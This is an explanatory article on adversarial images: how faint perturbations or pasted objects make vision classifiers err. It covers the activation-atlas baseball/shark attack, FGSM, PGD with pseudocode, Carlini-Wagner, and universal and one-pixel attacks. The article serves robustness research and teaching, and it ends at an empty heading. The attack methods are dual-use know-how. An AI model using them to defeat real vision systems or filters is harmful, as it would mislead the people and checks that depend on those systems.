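# Adversarial images: how small or pasted changes fool vision models, and what they reveal about learned features

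## How an image classifier decides and what makes an image adversarial

An adversarial image is a picture someone has deliberately changed, or combined with another picture, so that a computer vision model misclassifies it while people still recognise what it shows. A lecture from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, gives a typical case. A classifier labels a photograph "pig" with 91% confidence, but after a faint, carefully computed pattern is added, it labels the photograph "airliner" with 99% confidence.

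Security is one reason to study such images, since people may gain from making a system fail. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) give two more in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. A deliberate search for failures can distinguish a system that fails once in a billion cases from one that never fails, which random testing can hardly do. The errors also reveal a difference between machine and human vision that ordinary accuracy scores don't show. On some tasks where models beat people, an attacker can still reduce the model's accuracy to the level of guessing. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) judge that human vision remains far more robust than any neural network, despite more than ten years of research on the problem.

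### From pixels to probabilities

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, each holding three whole numbers from 0 to 255 for red, green and blue. A photograph of 800 by 600 pixels is therefore a list of 1.44 million numbers. A classifier is a function that turns such a list into one score for each class in a fixed set.

The simplest image classifier scores each class by multiplying every pixel value by a weight and adding up the results. *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*, a Stanford lecture by Li, Adeli and colleagues (2026), uses an example image of four grey pixels with the values 56, 231, 24 and 2. The weights for "cat" are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0, plus a constant of 1.1, so the cat score is 11.2 − 115.5 + 2.4 + 4.0 + 1.1 = −96.8. The dog score is 437.9, so the classifier labels the image "dog". In a classifier this simple, anyone who knows the weights can easily work out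 how a change to the image will affect the scores. For example, brightening the second pixel by one level lowers the cat score by 0.5 and raises the dog score by 1.3.

A neural network stacks many steps of this sort. Each unit in the first layer takes a weighted sum of pixel values and applies a simple rule to it, often replacing negative sums with zero. The result is the unit's activation. Each later layer takes the previous layer's activations as its input. Units in early layers tend to respond to edges and patches of colour, and units in later layers to textures and parts of objects, such as fur or wheels. A pattern that the network detects and uses is called a feature. A single unit can represent a feature, or a particular combination of activations across many units can, which researchers call a direction in activation space. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights over a large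 set of labelled images to raise the probability of the right class. Nobody writes the features in by hand, so they are whatever patterns helped the network do this.

The last layer produces the raw class scores, called logits. To turn logits into probabilities, the classifier applies the softmax function, which raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

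pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(z_K))

Here zᵢ is the logit of class i and K is the number of classes. In an example from Li and colleagues, a picture of a cat gets a logit of 3.2 for cat and logits of 5.1 and −1.7 for two other classes. The exponentials are 24.5, 164.0 and 0.18, and the probabilities are 0.13, 0.87 and 0.00. The classifier is wrong, and fairly confident, because the logit for one wrong class is 1.9 higher than the logit for cat.

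Class probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, since adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. With two classes, if the leading class's logit is higher by d, its probability is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), so a lead of 3 gives about 95%. Suppose the leading class is correct, and a change to the image lowers its logit by 2.35 and raises the other class's logit by 2.35. The gap moves by 4.7, so the wrong class now leads by 1.7, with a probability of about 85%. These fairly small changes in the two logits are enough to make the classifier confidently wrong. In the pig example, going from 91% pig to 99% airliner requires the gap between those two logits to move by at least about 6.9, however many other classes there are.

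Softmax confidence measures how far one class is ahead of the other classes the model can choose from. It includes no separate check on whether the image resembles anything in the training data, so a high percentage offers little protection against adversarial images.

### The datasets and models in most experiments

This research repeatedly uses two collections of labelled photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes, and each image is 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers. The usual version of ImageNet has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, many of them as specific as a breed of dog or a species of shark. Models commonly take ImageNet pictures at 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers.

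Convolutional networks, such as the VGG and ResNet families, were the standard image models of the 2010s. They slide small filters across the picture, so each filter looks for the same pattern at every position. Vision transformers, which came later, cut the picture into square tiles and use information from all the tiles to represent each one.

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is a family of models that each have an image encoder and a text encoder. Training brings the two encoders' outputs close together when a caption belongs to an image. CLIP has no fixed set of classes. Salvatore and colleagues explain that to use it as a classifier, one writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a cat", measures how similar the image's representation is to each caption's, and picks the class with the highest score. The differences in score can be small. Natural images typically score about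 0.3 against a vague caption that fits them, while white noise scores about 0.25 against the same caption. Many later vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, reuse CLIP's image encoders.

### The discovery of 2013

In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026) trace attacks on learned classifiers back to the early 2000s, when researchers slipped spam past filters by slightly changing the wording and got past fingerprint readers with fake fingers. They call it a misconception that the field began with deep networks.

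In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, first posted on 21 December 2013, Szegedy and colleagues (2013) took photographs that a strong network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would make it choose another class. They found that changes too faint to notice could switch the network's answer to an arbitrary class, and they named the resulting pictures "adversarial examples". This was surprising because a tiny change to the pixels cannot turn one kind of object into another, so a network that generalises well to new photographs should ignore it. According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, Battista Biggio and colleagues independently reached a similar method the same year, working mainly with simpler models that separate malicious inputs from benign ones.

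A second, odder finding was that the same perturbation often caused errors in a different network trained on a different part of the dataset. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the perturbations were not a random artefact of learning, because a perturbation that exploited one network's accidental weak spots should have had little effect on another. Much of the later argument over what models learn starts from the observation that perturbations carry over between networks.

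### The formal definition and the budget

Write x for the original image, as a list of d numbers rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and y for its correct class. The attacker adds a perturbation δ, another list of d numbers. The image x + δ is adversarial if it meets three conditions:

- the class with the highest logit on x + δ is not y;
- ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε, meaning that the size of δ under a stated norm stays within a budget ε;
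- every number in x + δ still lies between 0 and 1.

The third condition, which *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022) states explicitly, ensures that the result is a valid image. Many papers also require that the classifier label the original x correctly, because otherwise there is no correct prediction to change.

A norm measures the size of δ as a single number. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. The usual L-infinity budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 0.031, which means the attacker can change every colour value at once by up to 8 of its 255 steps. A red value of 120, for example, may end anywhere from 112 to 128. Smaller budgets can be enough to fool a network. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) shows a photograph of a robin that the network VGG-19 classifies correctly with 98.23% confidence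 but misclassifies after changes of at most 4/255.

The L2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. It limits the total change, but the attacker can choose how to spread it. If all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image move by the full 8/255, the L2 norm of the perturbation is 0.031 × √3,072, or about 1.74. Turning one black pixel white gives an L2 norm of √3, or about 1.73. The two changes are nearly equal in L2, but under L-infinity the white pixel is about 32 times the 8/255 limit. By comparison, two CIFAR-sized images of random noise are about 22.6 apart in L2 distance. A perturbation budget is meaningful only when its norm is given, and results under different norms can't be meaningfully compared.

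Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly when an attacker may use any perturbation within the budget. One ordinary CIFAR-10 network that Salvatore and colleagues examined classified 94.78% of unaltered test images correctly but had a robust accuracy of 0% at a budget of 8/255. Nobody can try every perturbation, since a single CIFAR-10 image can have around 10^3,780 of them within that budget. Researchers instead run the strongest attacks they have and count the images still classified correctly, so a published figure is an upper bound that a better attack may lower.

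### What the attacker wants and knows

A targeted attack aims for one chosen wrong answer, called the target class, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer. For a photograph of a cat, a targeted attacker might need the label "dog", but an untargeted attacker can use any label except "cat". A targeted attack is harder, and it also reveals more about a model, because the attacker has to find something that raises the model's score for a particular class.

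Attackers also differ in their access to the model. With white-box access, they know everything about it, including the weights, and can calculate how each pixel affects each logit. With black-box access, they can only submit images and see the output, which may be a full set of scores or just the winning label. NIST uses "gray-box" for cases in between, such as an attacker who knows a network's design but not its weights. An attacker without the weights can also compute the perturbation on an open model, called a surrogate, and hope that it transfers to the target, as perturbations did between the networks of 2013.

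Carlini and colleagues defend assuming white-box access, even though companies often keep their weights secret. They cite a principle from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. A model that withstands an attacker with full knowledge also withstands one with less, but a model that withstands the weaker attacker may still fail against the stronger one.

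### Faint changes and visible additions

The formal definition suits one family of adversarial images, in which a faint perturbation covers the whole picture. In the other family, the attacker leaves most of the picture unchanged and adds something plainly visible to part of it, such as a printed sticker, a written word or a second photograph. A norm budget describes this family badly.

If a sticker covers a square of 50 by 50 pixels in an ImageNet picture, about 5% of the area, and changes each value there by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the L-infinity norm of the change is 0.5, sixteen times the budget of 8/255. Raising the budget to 0.5 would allow the sticker, but it would also let the attacker turn every pixel of the picture the same middle grey, leaving nothing for a person to recognise. The L0 norm, which counts how many values have changed, suits stickers better, but it gives the same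 value for a compact sticker as for the same number of changed pixels scattered over the image. Papers on visible additions therefore usually specify the size and position of a region instead of a norm, and let the attacker put anything inside it.

Norms are an imperfect guide to what people notice, even for changes that cover the whole picture. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out that shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is barely visible, yet for most photographs the shift is large under any of the usual norms. They also question the emphasis on faint changes, because they looked for a real system whose attacker would need an undetectable change and found no compelling case. For example, someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign with stickers, put a bag over it or knock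 it down.

This is hard to answer as a criticism of security claims, and Carlini and colleagues largely accept it, calling the norm-bounded setting "highly limited". They argue for keeping the setting because it is exact enough for an experiment to refute a claim of robustness within a stated budget, and because a model that fails against tiny perturbations will almost certainly also fail against attackers with fewer restrictions.

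Faint perturbations are also useful for studying what models learn. A small enough perturbation leaves the content of the picture unchanged, so any change of answer is the model's error, and the cause must be something that people do not notice or do not use. A visible addition does change the content, so if someone pastes a baseball into a photograph of a whale and the classifier answers "baseball", it has arguably made no mistake. An answer that matches neither object is more informative. If adding the baseball changes the answer from "grey whale" to "great white shark", something in the ball must have counted as evidence for a shark.

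## The baseball that turns a grey whale into a great white shark

In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) found the baseball error by mapping the features inside an image classifier. They noticed a feature that looked out of place and worked out from it which object to paste into a photograph. Later researchers use the term "copy/paste attack" for attacks in which pasting one natural image into another causes a misclassification.

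The classifier was InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, a convolutional network that won the ImageNet classification contest in 2014. It passes an image through about ten layers, each with hundreds of units.

### How the atlas is built

A convolutional network applies the same units at every position in an image, so each layer has a separate list of activations for each position, with one number per unit. This list, called an activation vector, may hold 512 numbers and describes what the layer has detected in that part of the image.

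Carter and colleagues built the atlas of a layer in four steps:

1. They ran a million randomly chosen ImageNet training photographs through the network and recorded the activation vector at one random position in each, avoiding the edges.
2. They used UMAP, an algorithm that reduces data with hundreds of dimensions to two, to lay the million vectors out on a plane. Vectors that resemble each other mostly end up close together.
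3. They drew a grid over the plane and averaged the vectors within each cell.
4. For each average, they generated an image that produces similar activations, and placed it in the cell as an icon.

The last step relies on feature visualisation, which Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) describe in an article of that name. A program starts from random noise, calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the chosen activations, adjusts the pixels to strengthen those activations, and repeats this many times. One could instead collect photographs that strongly activate a unit, but these may also contain things that merely tend to appear alongside whatever the unit responds to. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) point out in *Zoom In* that everything in a generated image is there because it raised the activation.

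Without further constraints, the procedure produces noise and fine repetitive patterns that activate the unit strongly but look meaningless to people. *Feature Visualization* links these patterns closely to adversarial examples. One remedy is to shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly at random before each adjustment, so only patterns that survive these changes build up. The icons in an atlas therefore show features that people might recognise. They mostly leave out the faint patterns that small perturbations exploit, so the atlas is better suited to finding visible additions.

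Carter and colleagues also changed what the program maximises. Write v for the average vector in a cell and h for the vector that the generated image produces. The usual choice is the dot product h · v, which multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds up the results. But an image can get a high dot product by activating everything strongly, including units that have nothing to do with v. They used this instead:

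(h · v)^(n+1) / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)^n

The score equals the dot product of an image's activation vector h and the vector v, multiplied n times by the cosine of the angle between them, so images score higher when their activations have the same proportions as v. Suppose v is (1, 0). By dot product alone, an image with h = (4, 4) scores 4 and beats an image with h = (3, 0), which scores 3. With n = 2, the first image scores only 2, because its vector points 45 degrees away from v, and the second still scores 3.

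The atlas of a middle layer looks like a patchwork of textures and parts of objects. Animal heads fill one region, followed by fur, then legs and feet, then bare ground, sand and water. Other regions show printed text, people and round fruit.

### Which classes a feature supports

An icon gives an idea of what a set of activations responds to. It gives no idea of which answers those activations push the network towards. Carter and colleagues estimated this with attribution, using a formula from Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018), in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. For an activation vector h and a class c, it is

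attribution = h · ∇ₕ logit_c

The second term, the gradient, gives the rate at which the logit of class c changes as each activation in h rises. The attribution is the sum of each activation times its rate. If three units have activations of 2, 0.5 and 0, and rates of 0.3, −0.4 and 5, the attribution is 0.6 − 0.2 + 0 = 0.4. The third unit could strongly affect this class, but it contributes nothing here because it is inactive.

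The result approximates how much of the class's logit comes from h, or how far the logit would fall if all the activations in h dropped to zero. The method treats the rest of the network as linear, so the rates stay the same however much the activations change. This is true for mixed5b, the last layer before the logits. It is only an approximation for earlier layers, where changing the activations can alter the rates. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* describes the method as sound between neighbouring layers and more doubtful over longer distances, and adds that perhaps no existing attribution method is quite right.

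Averaging the attributions within a cell shows which classes the cell tends to support across many photographs. Some results are easy to understand. Icons that show only water support "starfish" and "stingray". The class "fireboat" draws on separate icons for windows, cranes and water, and the windows support "streetcar" even more strongly than "fireboat". Sharing features like this is normal in a network with 1,000 classes, and usually harmless, because other features separate the classes. For example, a streetcar seldom has water around it, so water helps the network tell a fireboat from a streetcar.

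### From the shark's teeth to the baseball

To compare two classes, Carter and colleagues kept the activations that contributed strongly to them. They arranged the icons for these activations from left to right by the difference in attribution, from those that contributed more to one class to those that contributed more to the other.

In the comparison of "grey whale" with "great white shark", one odd icon for the shark could have shown either rows of white teeth in a pink mouth or the red seams of a baseball. The same feature appeared in the mixed5b atlas for "great white shark" alone. Carter (2019) notes in a Google blog post that the other icons there included water and triangular fins, as one would expect. The odd feature had high attribution to many kinds of ball, with "baseball" at the top. The network seemed to use one detector both for red stitching on white leather and for a shark's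 teeth and gums.

If so, a baseball anywhere in the picture should count as evidence for a shark. Carter and colleagues pasted a picture of a baseball into an ImageNet photograph of a grey whale. With a small ball, the network's top answer changed to "great white shark". When they enlarged the ball, the answer changed to "baseball".

The attributions suggest why the ball's size matters. The stitching supports "baseball" more than "great white shark", but in a photograph of a whale at sea, "great white shark" starts with a score much closer to the top one. The invented logits below show how this could work, assuming that each position where the network detects stitching adds 0.5 to the shark's logit and 1.5 to the baseball's. They ignore the effect of the ball covering part of the image.

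| Positions with stitching | Grey whale | Great white shark | Baseball | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9 | 0 | grey whale |
| 4 | 10 | 11 | 6 | great white shark |
| 12 | 10 | 15 | 18 | baseball |

Only the result with the small ball is a clear error, since the picture does contain a baseball but no shark.

The starting photograph probably made the attack easier. WIRED's *Shark or Baseball?* (2019) describes it as a fin cutting through the water, and the reporter could not tell which animal the fin belonged to. A little extra evidence may therefore have been enough to change the network's answer. *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) finds that copy/paste attacks in general are much easier between related classes than unrelated ones.

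### Air tanks and noodles

In a comparison of "snorkel" with "scuba diver", clear tubes appeared on the snorkel side, as expected. The scuba side showed something round, shiny and metallic, with a strong attribution to "steam locomotive". Carter and colleagues concluded that the network was using its locomotive detectors to recognise divers' air tanks. When they pasted a picture resembling the metallic object into a photograph of a snorkeller, the scores followed much the same pattern as with the whale and the baseball.

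They call such detectors "multi-use" features. These respond to very different things that look alike, such as an air tank and a locomotive's boiler, which are both shiny metal cylinders. Multi-use features differ from the units that *Zoom In* calls polysemantic, which respond to things with no visible resemblance. One polysemantic unit in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and the images generated for it show whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets.

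Multi-use features are easier than polysemantic units to exploit by eye, because a multi-use feature's icon already looks like the object to paste. Attackers can exploit polysemantic units too, but it helps to have a program that lists what each one responds to. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) used such lists to generate images that fool CLIP in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*.

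The third example has a different cause. Comparing "frying pan" with "wok" revealed an icon on the wok side that looked like noodles and had a strong attribution to "carbonara". Noodles don't look like a wok, so the model isn't using one detector for both. Carter and colleagues suspect that the training photographs showed noodles in woks more often than in frying pans. Pasting noodles into a photograph of a frying pan lowered the original class's score less than the earlier patches had. The researchers had some reason to expect this, because the noodle icon lay nearer the middle of the comparison, where the difference in attribution is smaller.

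OpenAI's *Introducing activation atlases*, by two of the same researchers, reports that the noodles fool the network 45% of the time, and that some patches based on overloaded detectors succeed up to 93% of the time. It still finds the noodles particularly interesting, because the network has learned something that correlates with the right answer but does not make it right. A hiring or lending model that relied on such a correlation could treat people unfairly. The two causes probably need different remedies. Training on more photographs of noodles in frying pans should reduce the noodle error, but the training set already contains plenty of baseballs labelled "baseball", and the network still confused their stitching with teeth.

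### The larger test and its control

A single photograph proves little, especially one the researchers chose, so Carter and colleagues tried ten patches for each comparison, including the one they had already shown, on 1,000 ImageNet training images of the source class. The patches changed the answer to the target class in about 2 in 5 images. The rate rose to about 1 in 2 with the best of the four corners and the most effective size, but this favours the attack because it counts the best of several attempts.

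The network had trained on these photographs, so it would normally classify them better than new ones. If anything, this makes the success rate more impressive, though a test on new photographs would have shown directly how far the effect extends.

The patch might also change the answer simply by covering part of the picture. If it hides something the network uses to recognise a whale, the score for "grey whale" may fall below that of the second-ranked label, which for a large grey animal in the sea may well be "great white shark". The patch would then produce the predicted error even if the network had not linked baseballs with sharks.

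To check for this, Carter and colleagues compared each attack with a patch of random noise, which hides as much of the photograph as a baseball patch of the same size and adds an equally abrupt square to the scene. If hiding the whale were enough, noise would change the answer to "great white shark" as often as the ball did. If the ball succeeds more often, the difference must come from what the ball looks like.

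Because noise resembles no object, the comparison cannot show whether stitching in particular matters. Many other round or red-and-white objects might work as well, and patches of other everyday objects would have tested this. In their later work on automatic searches, Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell used a stricter control, with patches cut from photographs of the target class itself. The same search reproduced all nine copy/paste attacks on ImageNet classifiers that they knew of from earlier research, including three from Carter and colleagues, so the original examples do not depend on one team's choice of pictures.

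### What the atlas can miss

Carter and colleagues note that they tested the patches on only one network, that many pairs of classes yield no useful patch, and that some icons that look promising have little or no effect when someone pastes in a matching object. Patches that a computer optimises against the network work far more reliably, so an attacker would have little reason to use an atlas. They also think a different approach would be better for finding such errors systematically.

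The way the atlas is made also limits it. It can show only activations that occur in the sampled images, so a feature that none of those images activates will have no icon. Grid size matters more than the number of images, since 100,000 images were often enough, but a large cell can hide a rare feature by averaging it with its neighbours. The atlas also shows little about new combinations of features, such as a whale beside a baseball, so somebody still had to look at the icon, think of a baseball and try it.

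Casper, Nadeau and colleagues knew from another method that a blue object can make the network they studied mistake an Indian elephant for an African one. For comparison, in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (2021), they used a procedure inspired by the atlas but simpler, generating images that maximise the logit of each class. The African elephant images contained no more blue than the Indian ones. This suggests that pictures of what a class looks like to a network can miss objects that only matter when a particular animal is already in the scene.

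### Why predicting an error is better evidence than explaining one

It is easy to find a plausible explanation for an error after seeing it. *ATLAS-AL* (2026), which presents a method of searching for misclassified images, reports pictures of stingrays that a classifier labels "great white shark". It concludes that the model most likely relies more on the ocean around a shark than on the shark's own features. That may be correct, but stingrays also live in the ocean, and in InceptionV1 water counted as evidence for "stingray" too. The animal's colour or the outline of its fins would explain the label equally well. To choose between these explanations, one would have to change the background or the animal and see which change removes the error.

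Carter and colleagues had an explanation for the error before they observed it. The icon led them to a baseball and to one of 999 possible wrong answers, a pairing nobody would have reached by thinking about whales. Their guess could easily have failed. The icon might have shown only a shark's mouth that reminded people of a baseball, or the grid cell might have averaged vectors from baseballs and sharks that the network represented separately. In either case, a pasted baseball would have had no particular tendency to produce the answer "great white shark".

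Casper, Nadeau and colleagues point out that when a patch has been optimised against a network, it is hard to know whether it works because of the shapes people see in it or because of patterns they don't notice. The baseball was an ordinary photograph, and nobody had adjusted its pixels to suit InceptionV1, so a hidden pattern is a much less likely explanation.

Many comparisons led nowhere, so a fair measure of how well people can read an atlas would have to include the failed guesses. Olah, one of the atlas's authors, told WIRED that this kind of work often raises the worry that "maybe you're fooling yourself", for instance by finding familiar concepts in ambiguous pictures. The pasted ball shows that something about a baseball's appearance supports "great white shark", but it does not prove that the effect runs through the detector in the icon. A more direct test would be to hold that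 detector's activation at zero, paste the ball in again, and see whether the network again classifies the image as "grey whale".

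## Computing small perturbations with gradients

To find the baseball attack, a person had to look at an icon and think of an object to paste. An attacker who has the network's weights can calculate a faint perturbation without such insight, using almost the same procedure that trained the network.

During training, a number called the loss measures how badly the network does on a labelled image. The usual loss for a classifier is the cross-entropy:

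L(x, y) = −ln p_y

Here p_y is the probability that the network gives to the correct class y. A probability of 0.95 gives a loss of 0.05, and a probability of 0.15 gives a loss of 1.90. An algorithm called backpropagation works backwards through the layers to find the gradient of the loss, which is how fast the loss changes as each weight changes. The training program then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed, computes the gradient with respect to the pixel values, and changes those values in the direction that raises the loss.

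### The fast gradient sign method

In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues found each perturbation with a slow search that solved an optimisation problem many times over. A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed that a single gradient is often enough. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) treats the loss as if it were linear close to the original image. Write g for the gradient, a list with one rate gᵢ for each of the d input values. For a small perturbation δ,

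L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d

Under an L-infinity budget, each δᵢ can lie anywhere between −ε and ε, whatever the others are, so the attacker can maximise each product gᵢδᵢ separately. The best choice is ε where gᵢ is positive and −ε where it is negative. This gives the formula

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

where "sign" replaces each number in the gradient with +1, −1 or 0. Suppose an image has only three values, the gradient is (0.4, −0.1, 0.02) and ε is 0.03. The perturbation is (0.03, −0.03, 0.03), and the predicted rise in the loss is 0.03 × (0.4 + 0.1 + 0.02) = 0.0156. The third value hardly affects the loss, but it still moves by the full amount, because changing one more value uses up none of an L-infinity budget. Under an L2 budget this would be wasteful, and the best perturbation is proportional to the gradient itself.

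In a targeted attack, the attacker instead computes the loss for the target class t and changes the pixels to lower it. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives the formula as x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, t)).

The best-known example is a photograph of a panda, which surveys such as *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reprint. Goodfellow and colleagues used GoogLeNet and set ε to 0.007, which is about the smallest difference an 8-bit image can record on that network's input scale. The added pattern is too faint to see, but it changed the network's classification from "panda" to "gibbon".

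### How tiny changes add up

Changing pixel values by only one or a few brightness levels can fool a model because an image has a great many values, and the attacker can make all the changes push the model's output in the same direction.

Suppose that the correct class's lead over its nearest rival is a weighted sum of the inputs. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. Let every weight have size 0.001, some positive and some negative. If the attacker changes each input by 8/255 in the worst direction, every change reduces the lead by 0.001 × 8/255, and the total is

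150,528 × 0.001 × 8/255 ≈ 4.7

In the earlier softmax example, a shift of this size was enough to overturn a lead of 3.

Now suppose that the signs of the changes are random. About half of the changes raise the lead and half lower it, so they mostly cancel. The typical size of what remains grows with the square root of the number of inputs, which is about 388:

388 × 0.001 × 8/255 ≈ 0.01

Random noise with the same L-infinity and L2 norms would move the lead from 3 to perhaps 2.99 or 3.01. The gradient-based perturbation has nearly 400 times that effect.

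The effect also grows with the size of the picture. With weights of the same average size, the worst perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 inputs, would move the lead by only 0.1. Goodfellow and colleagues give the largest possible change as εmn, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight. They took the success of such a simple method as evidence that networks are fragile because they behave almost linearly.

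For a truly linear classifier, the method is exact. They tested one that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST, a collection of small black-and-white pictures of digits. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% with ε at 0.25, a quarter of the range from black to white. A deeper network misclassified 89.4% of digits altered in the same way, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Training on images with random changes of +ε or −ε to every pixel gave little protection, and a similar network trained this way still misclassified 86.2% of the FGSM images.

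But a deep network is not linear, so the gradient describes the loss accurately only near the point where the attacker computed it. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that FGSM caused error rates of about 63% to 69% on ImageNet for budgets from 2/255 to 32/255. Increasing the budget sixteenfold made little difference, presumably because a direction chosen at the start soon stops being a good one over a long step.

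### Projected gradient descent

The obvious improvement is to take several short steps and recompute the gradient after each. Alexey Kurakin and colleagues did this in 2016. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, added a random starting point and made the result, projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack of the following years. For an L-infinity budget it runs as follows:

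```
input: image x, correct class y, budget ε,
       step size α, number of steps T

z ← x + random numbers between −ε and ε
z ← clip z to the range 0 to 1

repeat T times:
    g ← gradient of L(z, y) with respect to z
    z ← z + α · sign(g)
    z ← clip z to the range x − ε to x + ε
    z ← clip z to the range 0 to 1

return z
```

The random start helps because the loss has many separate peaks within the budget, and a search that always begins at the original image may keep climbing the same low one. It also helps when training has made the loss unusually flat at the original image. Attackers often run the whole procedure from several starting points and keep the best result.

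The two clipping lines are the projection that gives the method its name. They replace any image outside the permitted region with the nearest one inside it. For example, with a budget of 8 levels, a red value of 120 can rise to at most 128. If the random start puts it at 125 and the gradient is positive twice in a row, steps of 2 move it to 127 and then 129, and the projection moves it back to 128. If the gradient there is negative, the next step lowers it to 126. FGSM can't reverse direction like this because it changes each pixel only once. For an L2 budget, the projection shrinks the whole perturbation to length ε whenever it is longer.

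To aim at a target class t, the attacker replaces L(z, y) with L(z, t) and subtracts the step instead of adding it. Targeting can help even when any wrong answer will do, because attacking several classes in turn and accepting the first error often succeeds where a single untargeted search gets stuck between classes.

Mądry and colleagues compared the methods, with a budget of 8/255, on a CIFAR-10 network they had trained to resist attacks. It correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered images, 56.1% after FGSM, 50.0% after seven steps of PGD and 45.8% after twenty. Testing it only with FGSM would therefore have overstated its robustness by at least ten percentage points.

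Mądry and colleagues also tested how much the starting point matters by running PGD from 100,000 random starts for each of five MNIST images and five CIFAR-10 images. The final images were far apart, but their losses were very similar, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients of the loss would do much better than PGD. The conjecture has held up fairly well for their own networks, but much less well for many defences that other researchers tested with PGD.

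### The Carlini-Wagner attack

PGD searches for the most damaging perturbation within a fixed budget. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, asked instead for the smallest perturbation that makes a network choose a given target class. The best known of their three attacks uses the L2 norm and minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

where f is a margin loss:

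f(x′) = max( highest logit among the other classes − logit of the target class, −κ )

With κ at zero, f is positive while any other class has a higher logit than the target. If the highest logit is 5 and the target's is 3, f is 2. Once the target's logit is the highest, f stays at zero and the search continues to reduce the size of the change. With a larger κ, the search continues until the target's logit is higher than every other by κ, which makes the network more confident in its error and the image more likely to fool other networks.

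The constant c sets how much the error matters compared with the size of the change. In one MNIST experiment, the attack rarely succeeded when c was below 0.1. It always succeeded when c was above 1, but the changes were larger than necessary. The program therefore uses a binary search to find a value of c close to the smallest one that works.

Pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1. Carlini and Wagner write each pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which lies in that range for every w, and optimise w instead of clipping the pixels. At the end they round the pixels to whole brightness levels. Their changes are so small that rounding can undo some of the effect, so if necessary they restore it by adjusting one pixel value at a time.

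They tried seven versions of f, and the best produced changes about a third as large as those from the worst, cross-entropy. Near a confidently classified image, cross-entropy for the target class barely responds to small changes. In their tests, its gradient was about a millionth near the original image and about a half near the closest adversarial image. No single value of c works well in both places, because a value large enough to start the search later puts too much weight on reaching the target class and too little on keeping the change small. Differences between logits change much more evenly between the two images.

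The attack became famous for breaking defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the probabilities that a first one produces. This defence had reduced the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but the new attacks succeeded on every image.

Carlini-Wagner is better than PGD for measuring how far an image is from the nearest error. If two networks both have a robust accuracy of zero at 8/255, PGD at that budget cannot show which is more fragile, but comparing the smallest successful changes can. Carlini-Wagner also lets the attacker control the confidence of the error. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) still uses it to find minimal changes, alongside tests with fixed budgets. The main drawback is the amount of computation it needs. In their comparison of loss functions, Carlini and Wagner tried 20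 values of c with 10,000 steps each, although most searches were nearly finished after 1,000 steps. Mądry and colleagues avoided much of this computation by using the margin loss inside PGD. On their CIFAR-10 network, 30 steps of this attack left an accuracy of 46.8%, so it was slightly weaker than 20 steps with cross-entropy, which left 45.8%.

### One perturbation for many images, and changes to one pixel

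All the attacks so far compute a new perturbation for each image. A universal perturbation is a single δ that causes errors on most images when added to them. To find one, an attacker can run PGD on the average loss over many images. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018) describes a version that uses a different random sample of the images at each step. The search takes longer, but afterwards the attacker can attack a new image just by adding δ.

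A one-pixel attack sets the L0 budget to a single pixel, which may take any colour. The change may be visible as a dot. Gradients are less useful here because they predict the effect of small changes, and this change is large. Attackers therefore usually search by trial and error, for instance with an evolutionary algorithm. Low-resolution images are easier to attack this way because one pixel makes up more of the picture.

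### AutoAttack and its four parts

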